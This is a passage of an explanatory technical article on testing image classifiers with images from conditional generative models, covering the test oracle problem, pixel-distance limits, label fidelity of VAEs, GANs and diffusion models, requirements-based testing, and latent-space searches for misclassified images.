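# Testing image classifiers with conditional generative models, and how to know the right label for a generated image

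## Why a test needs a right answer, and what small perturbations leave untested

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "palace" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from images that people have labelled. To measure a classifier's accuracy, developers keep some labelled images, called the test set, out of the training and count how often the classifier's output matches the label. ImageNet, the standard collection for this kind of work, holds about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

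A test set comes from the same source as the training images, so a classifier can score well on it and still fail on a dog in an unusual spot or a palace under a cloudy sky. Collecting and labelling more photographs costs money, and rare cases stay rare in a larger collection. Since the late 2010s, researchers have therefore also tested classifiers on images from conditional generators. A conditional generator takes a request, such as the class "dog", along with some random numbers, and returns a new image. Changing the random numbers produces a different dog. The tester feeds these images to the classifier under test and keeps the ones where its output differs from the intended label, which is the class the tester requested.

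Nobody has looked at the new image. If the generator was asked for a dog and the classifier returns "cat", the classifier may be wrong, or the generator may have produced a picture of a cat.

### The test oracle problem

To test a program, a tester gives it an input and decides whether the output is right. Whatever supplies the right answer is called the test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces to work by William Howden in 1978. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the right answer for a new test input, and software testers faced it long before anyone trained a network on photographs. It hardly arises for a program that squares numbers, since the tester can multiply. For other programs, the tester may be able to check the output against a written specification or against a second program that another team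 wrote independently. A crash counts as a fault even without a specification. When none of this helps, according to Barr and colleagues, a person is the last source of the answer.

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a class of programs that make the problem especially hard. People write these programs to find an answer they do not have, and would not need them if they had it. Image classifiers belong to this class. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that if we had direct access to the right label for every image, nobody would need to train a network to approximate it. We have no specification of "dog" in terms of pixel values.

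A classifier also doesn't crash when its input makes no sense. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compare it with a square-root function, which should raise an error when given a negative number. An animal classifier given a photograph of a car still returns the name of an animal.

### Borrowing the label of a nearby image

Testers usually get round this problem by taking an image with a known label, changing it slightly, and assuming that the label stays the same. Dunn and colleagues set this out formally. If O(x) is the right label for an image x, and f(x) is the label the classifier returns, then a test on x fails when f(x) ≠ O(x). The tester cannot compute O(x) for a new image, but knows O(x₀) for some labelled seed image x₀, where the search for a failure begins.

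A perturbation function t(x₀, p) turns the seed into a new image, where p holds the settings of the change. A similarity constraint d(p) is a yes-or-no check on those settings, and it must ensure that O(t(x₀, p)) = O(x₀) whenever p passes. The tester then searches for a p that passes the check and for which f(t(x₀, p)) ≠ O(x₀). Any such p gives a failing test, and the tester never has to work out O for the new image.

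In the most common version, p is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, and t simply adds them to the seed. The check is that the size of p stays at or under a small limit ε, which makes the change a norm-bounded perturbation. Two ways of measuring size dominate the literature:

‖p‖₂ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

‖p‖∞ = the largest |pᵢ|

The L2 distance between the old image and the new one is the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, an L∞ limit of 0.1 allows every value in the image to change by up to 0.1.

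Small perturbations are easy to produce, and the correct label for every failing image is already known. They also help test for a real threat, an attacker who alters an image too faintly for anyone to notice. They are less suited to finding failures in ordinary use. Riccio and Tonella regard tools that alter raw pixels as more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because such corruptions seldom occur in the field unless a camera malfunctions. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, also hold that small perturbations rarely correspond to realistic failures.

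The scheme depends on the similarity constraint, which by definition must preserve the label for every permitted change to every seed. In practice, testers using pixel distances choose an ε so small that the change is nearly invisible and assume that the label stays the same.

### What pixel distance measures

A toy example shows the weakness. The original image is 12 × 12 pixels, with one brightness value per pixel, and contains a "1" drawn as a vertical bar of seven white pixels on a black background. We make three changes, each to the original image. The first lightens the black background by 0.1. The second adds a stroke of three white pixels to the left of the bar's top end, which turns the "1" into a "7" as on a digital clock. The third moves the bar one column to the right, so seven pixels go from white to black and seven others go from black to white.

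| Change to the "1" | Pixels changed | L2 distance | L∞ distance | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighten the background by 0.1 | 137 | 1.17 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Add a three-pixel stroke | 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 7 |
| Move the bar one column | 14 | 3.74 | 1 | 1 |

The shifted "1" lies more than twice as far from the original in L2 distance as the "7" does, so any L2 limit that allows the shift also allows the "7". A tester who sets the limit at 1.5 gets correct labels but can test little beyond faint changes of shade. If the tester raises the limit to 4 to test shifted digits, the "7" is also allowed and is wrongly labelled "1". The L∞ distance cannot separate the two images at all.

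Measurements on real images give the same result. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) examined two 32 × 32 colour images, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. A person would still see the same dog and horse, but a classifier now labelled them "cat" and "truck". At least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values in each image had changed. The L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of 1.

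Images from different classes can be close together. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for near neighbours in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L2 distance, closer than a noisy copy of the same digit. Goodfellow had left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s.

So a small distance does not guarantee the label either, at least not at every limit in use. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on a digit classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter a correct output. One of the team edited digits by hand within that limit to try to turn them into different digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human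 judges agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on 12% of the edited images, so the proof, though correct, often guaranteed the wrong answer.

A limit of 0.4 is generous, but that doesn't show that published perturbation tests are full of wrong labels. Sharif and colleagues found that people could name a digit correctly only 3% of the time after an edit to about 4% of its pixels, but they warn against drawing that conclusion because they designed the edits to mislead people. An algorithm designed only to change a classifier's output doesn't need to make one digit look like another to people, and its perturbations may well be imperceptible.

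Repairing the method with a perfectly aligned distance would be as hard as solving the task that the network was trained to approximate. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is nearer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. With such a distance, one could classify any new image without error by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and returning the label of the nearest.

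### How far generated images lie outside the limits

According to Dunn and colleagues, testers working with ImageNet typically limit the L2 distance to 3 and the L∞ distance to 16/255, or about 0.06. An L2 change of 3, spread evenly over a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, the size they used, shifts each of the 786,432 values by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

An L2 distance of 22 is certainly too large to guarantee that an image keeps its label. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of that size replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. In another, a change of only 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Random noise of the same sizes leaves the crab and the goldfinch looking the same. Other images may change class at much smaller distances, since any object that takes up few pixels can be replaced with a small L2 change. The usual L∞ limit for ImageNet,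 16/255, looks no safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite a demonstration that a change of this size can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

When a dog moves across a lawn, dog and grass swap places in the image and many pixel values change greatly, but the right label is still "dog". Dunn and colleagues use this example to explain their tests, which make changes of this sort by adjusting features inside a generator. They measured how far each finished test lay from its seed across 1,000 seeds, and all of the tests lay well beyond both limits. Many of the L∞ distances cluster near 1, because at least one pixel value has usually changed from one extreme to the other.

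The L2 comparison is a little imprecise because L2 distance grows with the number of pixels, so a limit chosen for one image size does not carry over exactly to another. The gap is just as wide in L∞ distance, which does not depend on the number of pixels.

Hand-written changes test some of what small perturbations miss. A tester can rotate, blur or dim an image, or add artificial fog, and be fairly sure that the label is still correct. But each of these changes alters one property, chosen beforehand, regardless of what the image shows. None of them will replace the snow behind a husky with grass. Dunn and colleagues deliberately trained one network to tell palaces from castles by whether the sky was cloudy. Faint noise or uniform fog is unlikely to expose that fault.

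But two images can be far apart and still reveal the same flaw, so distance alone does not show that the two kinds of test find different faults. Dunn and colleagues checked this with adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on worst-case pixel perturbations and so resist them better than ordinary classifiers do. If both kinds of test exposed the same flaw, this training should help against both. They ran two of these classifiers on tests that EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, had misclassified. The two classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-perturbation tests correctly, but only 27% and 24% of the generated ones. On tests made against ResNet50, the architecture both are based on, they classified 36% and 32% of the pixel-perturbation tests correctly, and 25% and 22% of the generated ones.

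This is decent evidence for different faults, though weaker than it appears from the first set of numbers, because some of the generated images probably no longer showed the intended class. A hardened network that labelled such an image correctly would have been marked wrong.

### Adversarial examples without a distance limit

If pixel distance cannot guarantee that the label is right, one option is to define failures without it. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) did this in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, from the perspective of an attacker creating adversarial examples, which usually means inputs designed to make a classifier err. In their example, an attacker limited to small perturbations can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but might instead make a new one, smaller and in a different font, that every driver still reads as a stop sign.

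Their definition needs only an oracle o, which gives the right label for each image in some set 𝒪, and a classifier f. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x in 𝒪 with o(x) ≠ f(x). A perturbation-based adversarial example must also lie within distance ε of a test image x′ that has the same right label and that f classifies correctly. Every perturbation-based adversarial example is therefore also an unrestricted one. If the classifier calls the dog on the other side of the lawn a cat, that image is an unrestricted adversarial example but generally not a perturbation-based one.

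The containment depends on the clause about the shared label, which other definitions omit. Tramèr and colleagues, describing common practice, require only that the new image lie within ε of the old one and that the classifier's output change. They assume, rather than require, that the right label stays the same. If the strawberry picture fell within ε and the classifier returned "strawberry", the picture would count as an adversarial example under this definition, even though the classifier was right.

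At about the same time, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) arrived at the same name for a contest they proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Attackers could submit any image to a classifier that had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attack succeeded if every human judge agreed that the image unambiguously showed one of the two and the classifier confidently returned the other. The organisers pointed out that human judges have to check each image, because there is no similar labelled image to take the label from. Song and colleagues argued that their generator returned the requested class with high probability, but they still had people label the images that the classifier got wrong.

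### Valid, label-preserving, realistic

People checking whether an image's label is right must also decide whether any of the available labels fits. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's list, so validity depends on the task. A sharp photograph of a car is valid for an ImageNet classifier but not for a classifier of animals. Tramèr and colleagues include the same idea in their oracle, which may return a "garbage class" for an image that fits no label.

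Label preservation is the narrower question of whether the changed image still shows the class of its seed. One of Riccio and Tonella's examples began as a house number 5. The generated image was valid, since it clearly looked like a house number, but the people who judged it read it as a 1, so its label was wrong.

Realism is how hard it is to tell a generated image from a real one. A digitally altered image of a dog can look unrealistic and still clearly show a dog. Terminology varies across the field. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) treats input validity as having several dimensions, including whether an image keeps its core features.

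An apparent failure is a generated image on which the classifier's output differs from the intended label. It is a true failure only if the image does show the intended class. The combinations that matter are these:

| Generated image | Valid | Shows the intended class | Realistic | What an apparent failure amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A natural-looking dog, moved across a lawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | True failure |
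| A dog that someone has plainly doctored | Yes | Yes | No | True failure |
| A house number, intended as 5, that reads as 1 | Yes | No | Yes | The classifier may be right |
| A sharp picture of a car, for an animal classifier | No | No | Yes | No label on the list is right |
| A patchwork of fragments that forms no object | No | No | No | No label on the list is right |

Researchers disagree about the row with the doctored dog. Song and colleagues define 𝒪 as the images that look realistic to humans. On a strict reading, the doctored dog then has no right label, so no output on it can be an error. Dunn and colleagues reject the requirement that images look realistic. They argue that if a classifier recognises a palace but changes its output to "castle" when clouds are added, it is relying on the wrong feature, whether or not the image looks realistic. They add that anyone who wants classifiers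 to see as people do should care about all images that people can recognise, including unrealistic ones.

Weissl and colleagues point out that visible artefacts and distortions make a failure harder to interpret, since the artefact may be what changed the output. This objection applies less to Dunn and colleagues' palace, because the classifier correctly labelled the seed, which came from the same generator and probably had many of the same artefacts. Without such a seed for comparison, an odd-looking image is much weaker evidence about clouds. A tester who wants to know how often a classifier will fail on real photographs needs realistic images in any case, and each kind should appear about as often as it would in use.

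## Choosing a conditional generator and checking that it obeys the request

Anyone who tests a classifier with a conditional generator has to assume that each image shows the requested class. How often this is true depends on the type of generator, a few settings the tester controls, and how much the tester asks for. The settings that make images match the request more often also make them more alike, so a tester can't simply choose the strongest settings.

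### Where the request enters

Testers use variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. All three turn a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, into an image.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks that train together. The encoder compresses a training image x into a small region of the latent space, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a point in that region. In a conditional VAE both networks also receive the label y. Training maximises

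E[log p(x | z, y)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z))

The expression before the minus sign is higher when the decoder rebuilds the image more accurately. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's regions q differ from a standard normal distribution p(z). After training, the tester draws z from that distribution and gives it to the decoder with the label "7" to get a new image of a 7. VAEs train reliably, but their images of complicated scenes tend to be blurry.

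A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator, and has no encoder. The generator makes an image from z, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator at telling real images from generated ones and improving the generator at making images that the discriminator rates as real. In a plain conditional GAN, both networks also receive the label, so the discriminator can reject a convincing 3 paired with the label "7".

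Song and colleagues made their unrestricted adversarial examples with an auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which handles the label differently. Only the generator receives it. The discriminator has to work the class out from the image, and it has one output for "real or generated" and another for the class. The original training objective uses two quantities:

L_S = E[log P(real | real image)] + E[log P(generated | generated image)]

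L_C = E[log P(y | real image)] + E[log P(y | generated image)]

Here y is the known label of a real image or the intended label of a generated one. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise L_S + L_C and the generator to maximise L_C − L_S. The generator's objective therefore increases when the discriminator classifies its image as real and when it assigns the image to the requested class. But the discriminator is a neural network that can misclassify images, and training rewards the generator just as much for an image mistaken for the requested class as for one that shows it.

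BigGAN, the generator in Dunn and colleagues' ImageNet tests, is a much larger conditional GAN. It has a learned vector for each class, which is fed into almost every stage of the generator along with a portion of z. StyleGAN passes z through a small "mapping" network to get an intermediate vector w, which controls every layer. The coarse layers mostly determine pose and shape, and the fine layers determine colour and texture. In class-conditional versions, the mapping network takes both the label and z as input.

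To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to an image in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed latent space, and a decoder turns the result into a full-size image. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network receives at every step.

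Some diffusion models take a class number instead of text. Weissl and colleagues used one of these for their ImageNet tests. A class number identifies the intended class even when two classes share a name. ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and the prompt "a picture of a crane" fits both.

### What each generator costs

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) give the fullest comparison in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They used a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the same testing procedure on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. They made 100 seed images per task with each generator and counted how many the classifier under test assigned to the intended class.

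| Dataset | Generator | Training time (minutes) | Time per image (milliseconds) | Seeds the classifier labels as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 6 | 0.27 | 99% |
| MNIST | GAN | 9 | 0.7 | 99% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 405 | 961 | 87% |
| SVHN | VAE | 93 | 4.07 | 66% |
| SVHN | GAN | 86 | 1.75 | 84% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 572 | 1,213 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 423 | 2.51 | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 450 | 1.73 | 69% |
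| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 362 | 1,903 | 87% |
| ImageNet | VAE | 2,521 | 11.9 | 14% teddy bear, 25% pizza |
| ImageNet | GAN (BigGAN) | 21,600 | 20.7 | 85% teddy bear, 99% pizza |
| ImageNet | Diffusion | 30 | 1,946 | 87% teddy bear, 73% pizza |

The training times are not directly comparable. Stable Diffusion was already trained on a huge collection of captioned images, and Maryam and colleagues only fine-tuned it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The 30 minutes for ImageNet also covered only teddy bears and pizzas, while BigGAN's 15 days covered all 1,000 classes.

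Time per image matters more in the long run, because a search for failures needs thousands of images. Their search runs for at most 250 rounds of 25 images, or 6,250 images for one seed. At the average speeds in the table, an unsuccessful search takes about two minutes with BigGAN and almost three and a half hours with Stable Diffusion. On their own hardware, Weissl and colleagues needed roughly 110 to 120 seconds per test case for a StyleGAN search on ImageNet, and they estimated about 1,150 seconds for the same search with a diffusion model. Methods that need fewer images per failure can make up for slower generation.

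Testers therefore have little reason to use a diffusion model for digits. For photographs, a small VAE is a poor choice, and the tester must choose between a large GAN, which is slow to train, and a diffusion model, which is slow to run. Downloading a trained BigGAN avoids the 15 days of training.

The VAE rows measure something different from the other rows, because these VAEs were unconditional and nobody requested a class from them. Maryam and colleagues passed labelled test images through the encoder and decoder and kept the original labels. The 14% for teddy bears therefore measures how badly the VAE damaged pictures of teddy bears, not whether it follows requests.

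### Why agreement is not correctness

The last column shows how often the classifier's output matches the request given to the generator. Either can be wrong, so this is not the share of images with correct labels.

Let q be the share of generated images that do show the requested class. Let a be the share of those that the classifier labels as requested, and b the share of the remaining images that it also labels as requested. Then the agreement is

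s = q·a + (1 − q)·b

A tester who knows only s cannot work out q. For example, the 87% agreement for diffusion on CIFAR-10 could occur if every image showed the requested class and the classifier got 13% of them wrong. It could also occur if only three quarters of the images showed the requested class, and the classifier got all of those right and gave the requested label to 48% of the rest.

The classifier's accuracy on real photographs doesn't show how well the generator obeys the request either. The ImageNet classifier in this comparison is 75% accurate, yet it labeled 99 of BigGAN's 100 pizza images as pizza. Pizza may be an easy class, or BigGAN may generate unusually typical pizzas, in which case the high agreement partly reflects a lack of variety.

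In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with "A picture of a" followed by the class name, for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. A standard ResNet-50 classifier returned the requested class for 68% of the images. When they replaced each class name with a learned text vector fitted to ImageNet's photographs of the class, agreement rose to 74%. The vectors may have fixed some cases where Stable Diffusion generated the wrong object for a name. They may also have made the images look more like ImageNet, which would help the classifier even if the earlier images had shown the right objects.

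Agreement between the classifier and the requested label is still useful for picking seeds. A search for a change that breaks the classifier has to start from an image that the classifier gets right, so Maryam and colleagues discard the others. Weissl and colleagues do the same on ImageNet and describe it as checking that the starting image is valid. This is circular as a check on the label, because it relies on the classifier being tested. It keeps images that don't show the requested class when the classifier makes the same mistake as the generator, and it discards images that do show the class but are misclassified, which are real failures found without any search.

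### Trading variety for obedience

StyleGAN users control the balance with a setting called truncation. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, give the formula as

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average intermediate vector and ψ (psi) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with w = (1.2, 1.6) and w̄ = (0.2, −0.4). The difference between them is (1.0, 2.0). At ψ = 0.5 half of that difference remains, so w′ = (0.7, 0.6). At ψ = 1 the vector stays as it was, and at ψ = 0 every latent vector turns into the average.

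Vectors near the average tend to give typical, well-formed images, while distant ones give odd poses and more malformed objects. In a class-conditional StyleGAN, the label affects the image only through w, so if w̄ is an average over all classes, strong truncation weakens the label's effect. At ψ = 0, a request for a dog and a request for a ship would give practically the same picture. Using a separate average for each class avoids this.

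Merabishvili and colleagues generated tests at several values of ψ and measured variety with LPIPS, a distance between images that compares features inside a neural network instead of pixels. Between no truncation and ψ = 0.5, the average distance between tests fell from 0.194 to 0.143 on MNIST, from 0.240 to 0.170 on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and from 0.424 to 0.338 on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, people accepted more of the images as valid at ψ = 0.5 than without truncation. Each average distance comes from at most 25 images that had passed human inspection, and on MNIST variety was higher at ψ = 0.9 than without truncation. The overall decline is believable, but this evidence is too weak to support a choice between values as close as 0.6 and 0.7.

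Diffusion models have a guidance scale instead. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε_empty + g(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for some value without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A scale of g = 1 gives 0.5, the same as the prediction with the prompt. A scale of 1.4 gives 0.62, and 3.5 gives 1.25. Larger scales exaggerate the prompt's effect, so images follow the text more closely and resemble each other more. Very large scales can also reduce image quality.

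Maryam and colleagues set the scale to 3.5 when making seeds and 1.4 when altering them. They said they wanted variety among the seeds and adherence to the label during the alterations. But by their own description of the scale, these values do the reverse, so the image is held to its label least strongly while the search is pushing it away from its seed.

No value of either setting guarantees the label. A generator that obeys the request closely also tends to produce typical pictures, such as a whole pizza seen from above, which a classifier is most likely to get right. A tester looking for rare failures needs unusual images, but the generator is least reliable on those.

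### Requests longer than a class name

A tester can use a text prompt to ask for a class in a particular setting. The simplest way is to add words, as in "a picture of a dog in snow". Dünkel and colleagues found this too crude for measuring the effect of snow. The extra words can change the shape and layout of the picture even when the latent vector stays the same, so the tester may be comparing two different dogs instead of the same dog with and without snow.

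Instead, they built sliders by training a LoRA add-on for each class and condition to capture the difference between, say, "dog" and "dog in snow". The model's weights become θ + s·θ_LoRA, where s sets the strength, so the same dog can appear in light or heavy snow. The add-on stays off during the early denoising steps, which determine the layout. The resulting benchmark has 14 changes of weather or style at five strengths. They tested more than 40 classifiers, whose ranking depended on both the type of change and its strength. At high strengths the snow can hide the dog completely, so the benchmark also needs an automatic filter for images that no longer show the intended class.

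Other recent work automates the writing of prompts. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent investigates which features a classifier's confidence score depends on. It requests images, such as a dog standing on grass, receives the score for each, and can compare versions of a scene in different seasons. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) describes a system that rewrites captions, using edits intended to keep the label, and generates images from the new captions. Classifiers' accuracy fell by about 45% on several benchmarks, more than on earlier stress tests. The system works without human involvement, so part of that drop may come from edits that changed the correct label.

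A request can also be a picture. ControlNet attaches a trainable network to a frozen diffusion model so that an edge drawing, a pose or a map of where the objects go can steer the generated image. Weissl and colleagues used such maps to lay out street scenes. Training a ControlNet requires many images with matching control pictures, which limits the layouts a tester can request.

Longer requests give the generator more to get wrong. *MetaLogic* (2025) measured this by giving two text-to-image models, Flux and DALL-E 3, pairs of prompts that differ in wording but are logically equivalent. Swapping the order of the items, the mildest rewording, produced mismatched images in 54% of cases, regrouping them in 73%, and applying the distributive law in 86%. Common errors included missing objects, duplicated objects and objects in the wrong place. Prompts with "or" had a higher mismatch rate (62%)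 than prompts with "and" (45%), but two different pictures can both satisfy "a cat or a dog", so the rate for "and", which is still high, is the better guide to how often the models fail to follow a request. Flux is also the generator used in the most systematic attempt so far to turn written requirements into image tests.

### From a written requirement to a test

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices must trace each software test back to a requirement. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) extends this practice, called requirements-based testing, to neural networks. Each requirement has a precondition (the "if" part), which describes the input, and a postcondition (the "shall" part), which limits the output. For example, one requirement for an ImageNet classifier is that if an image shows a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, the classifier shall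 label it as some kind of bird. *RBT4DNN* uses the precondition as the prompt and the postcondition as the test oracle.

The method begins with a glossary of terms, such as "has feathers", that are true or false of an image. A program labels every training image with the terms that apply to it. For ImageNet, Mozumder and colleagues asked a visual question-answering model a yes-or-no question about each term. For MNIST, they used software that measures the thickness, height and slant of each digit. For simulated driving scenes, they used a graph that records which vehicle is in which lane and how far away it is.

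Next, the program selects the training images whose terms satisfy the precondition and captions each one with the precondition's text. Flux is then fine-tuned on these pairs with a separate LoRA for each requirement, which took between 52 and 83 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. The tester prompts the fine-tuned model with the same text, draws as many latent vectors as needed, and runs the network under test on the resulting images. The test passes when the network's output N(t) for a generated image t satisfies the postcondition. For the bird requirement, N(t) must be one of ImageNet's 59 bird labels.

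Flux was fine-tuned because prompting alone did not work well enough. When prompted for a view through a car's windshield, the original model moved the camera up and down and drew cars driving in the opposite direction.

Accepting any bird makes the expected answer much more likely to be right, since it holds whether the generator returns a pelican or a hen. But the test then cannot catch a classifier that mistakes pelicans for hens. Other requirements in the study keep a single expected label and vary something else. The classifier must still label a very thick 7 as a 7, and must still detect eyeglasses on a face in a hat. Mozumder and colleagues chose pairs of features that rarely appear together in the data, typically in fewer than 1% of images, so an ordinary test set has few examples of them.

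A separate yes-or-no classifier was trained for each glossary term and run on the generated images to check that they matched the request. Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the images matched the precondition; the average for driving was 82.3%. Training one LoRA on several requirements at once made the match worse.

The checkers have faults too. One requirement called for eyeglasses and wavy hair, and only 54.6% of the real photographs labelled as meeting it passed the check. The researchers looked at ten rejected photographs and found four people without wavy hair and one without glasses, so some of the human labels the checker relied on were wrong.

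Even if the 91.9% figure were accurate, a tester could not work out from it alone how many of the failures are real. Suppose 80 of 1,000 images don't match the request, and 60 of those fail the test. Suppose the classifier also fails on 3% of the 920 good images, or about 28. Then 60 of the 88 apparent failures, or 68%, come from generator errors, even though 92% of the images were good. Mismatched images are more common among the failures than in the full set, and their share of the failures grows as the classifier improves.

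Mozumder and colleagues report "false positive rates" below 11.5%, but they calculate these as a share of all tests. For each of the ten cases in which more than 10% of tests failed, they inspected 30 failing images. Most failures matched the precondition. The exception was a requirement that a driving network accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. All 30 images inspected for it had a vehicle within that distance. The reported false positive rate for this requirement was 11.3%, although the sample suggests that all of its failures were false positives.

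The researchers traced the problem to the training images, some of which showed a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. These images satisfy the precondition, but the generator had evidently not learned the distance. After the researchers removed them and retrained, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image also violated the precondition.

The same arithmetic applies to their ImageNet result. They estimate a false positive rate of 2.3% for the insect requirement, and no classifier failed more than 6.3% of the tests for any requirement. If they calculated the false positive rate in the same way, more than a third of the images behind the insect failures did not show what the prompt asked for. Some of the other failures were debatable. A typical one was an image of a moth on a daisy, which the classifiers labelled a daisy.

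### Images a generator cannot supply

A GAN's generator gets feedback only on the images it produces. If all its huskies stand in snow and look convincing, training may do little to push it towards huskies on grass, even when the training set has plenty of them. This is called mode dropping. In severe cases, called mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image. VAEs and diffusion models are less prone to this because their training objective covers every training image, but strong guidance during sampling can still remove the unusual images.

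No generator can be relied on to produce things that were missing from its training data. Maryam and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each generator on the classifier's own training set, which makes the comparison fair but also means that a VAE or GAN lacks the same examples as the classifier. A pretrained text-to-image model has been trained on far more data, but fine-tuning it on a narrow requirement still takes examples, and Mozumder and colleagues had fewer than 300 for several of their requirements.

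Newer generators that make better-looking images do not necessarily make more varied ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with ones trained entirely on generated images. The one trained on photographs classified 73.0% of real test images correctly. Accuracy was 45.5% when the training images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only 19.3% and 9.9% when they came from the newer Flux-dev and Qwen. The Qwen-trained network still classified 97.9% of new Qwen images correctly.

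The decline isn't steady across all the models, and differences in visual style probably explain part of it. But near-perfect scores on generated images suggest that these generators make the classes easy to tell apart, which is a drawback when the tests are meant to be difficult. Testers can also use the experiment's method to compare generators before choosing one, by training a small classifier on each generator's images and measuring its accuracy on real photographs.

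Comparing generated images with the training set is easier but reveals less. Mozumder and colleagues found that the mix of glossary terms was similar in their generated images and the matching training images, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence between 0.004 and 0.071, where 0 means identical distributions. This comparison covers only features in the glossary, and it treats the training data as the standard. If a kind of image is missing from both the training data and the generator's output, its absence doesn't affect the divergence, and searching the latent space won't find failures on it.

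## Searching the generator's input for images the classifier gets wrong

The simplest way to look for failures is to draw latent vectors at random, generate an image from each and run the classifier on it. This finds few failures in a good classifier. When Maryam and colleagues generated 100 handwritten digits with their GAN, the classifier returned the intended digit for 99 of them. The generator and classifier were trained on the same images, so most randomly generated images look like digits the classifier already handles well.

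If the classifier mislabels a fraction p of the generated images, a tester must generate 1/p images on average to find one error. If p is 1 in 10,000, this takes about seven seconds with the GAN and 2.7 hours with Stable Diffusion, at the speeds Maryam and colleagues measured. Most of the apparent failures may be the generator's errors rather than the classifier's.

A search starts from a seed that the classifier gets right and changes the latent vector until the classifier's output changes. A well-aimed change can move the output much more than a random change of the same size. Suppose the latent vector has 100 entries, and raising any entry by 1 moves the score for one wrong class up or down by 1. If we change every entry by 0.1 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1 × √100 = 1. If we instead change every entry by 0.1 in the direction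 that raises the score, the score rises by 0.1 × 100 = 10. Song and colleagues use a similar linear approximation to explain why a small, well-aimed change to a latent vector can change the classifier's output.

Running the same search on raw pixels gives images that are hard to use. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) ran a simple trial-and-error search twice from random starting values, once over raw pixels and once over the latent vector of a VAE trained on digits. Both runs looked for an image that would make the activity inside the classifier unusual to the same set degree, and both did about equally well. The pixel search returned something like television static, while the latent search returned a recognisable digit.

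### Following the classifier's gradient

Song and colleagues look for an image that shows one class, such as a 3, and that the classifier assigns to another, such as an 8. They combine three terms into one loss and adjust the latent vector z to make it smaller:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3))

L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3))

Here g(z, 3) is the image the generator makes from z when the tester requests a 3, and f(8 | g(z, 3)) is the classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, that this image is an 8. The sum runs over the m entries of z, and z⁰ is the random vector where the search begins. c is the auxiliary classifier trained alongside the AC-GAN. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

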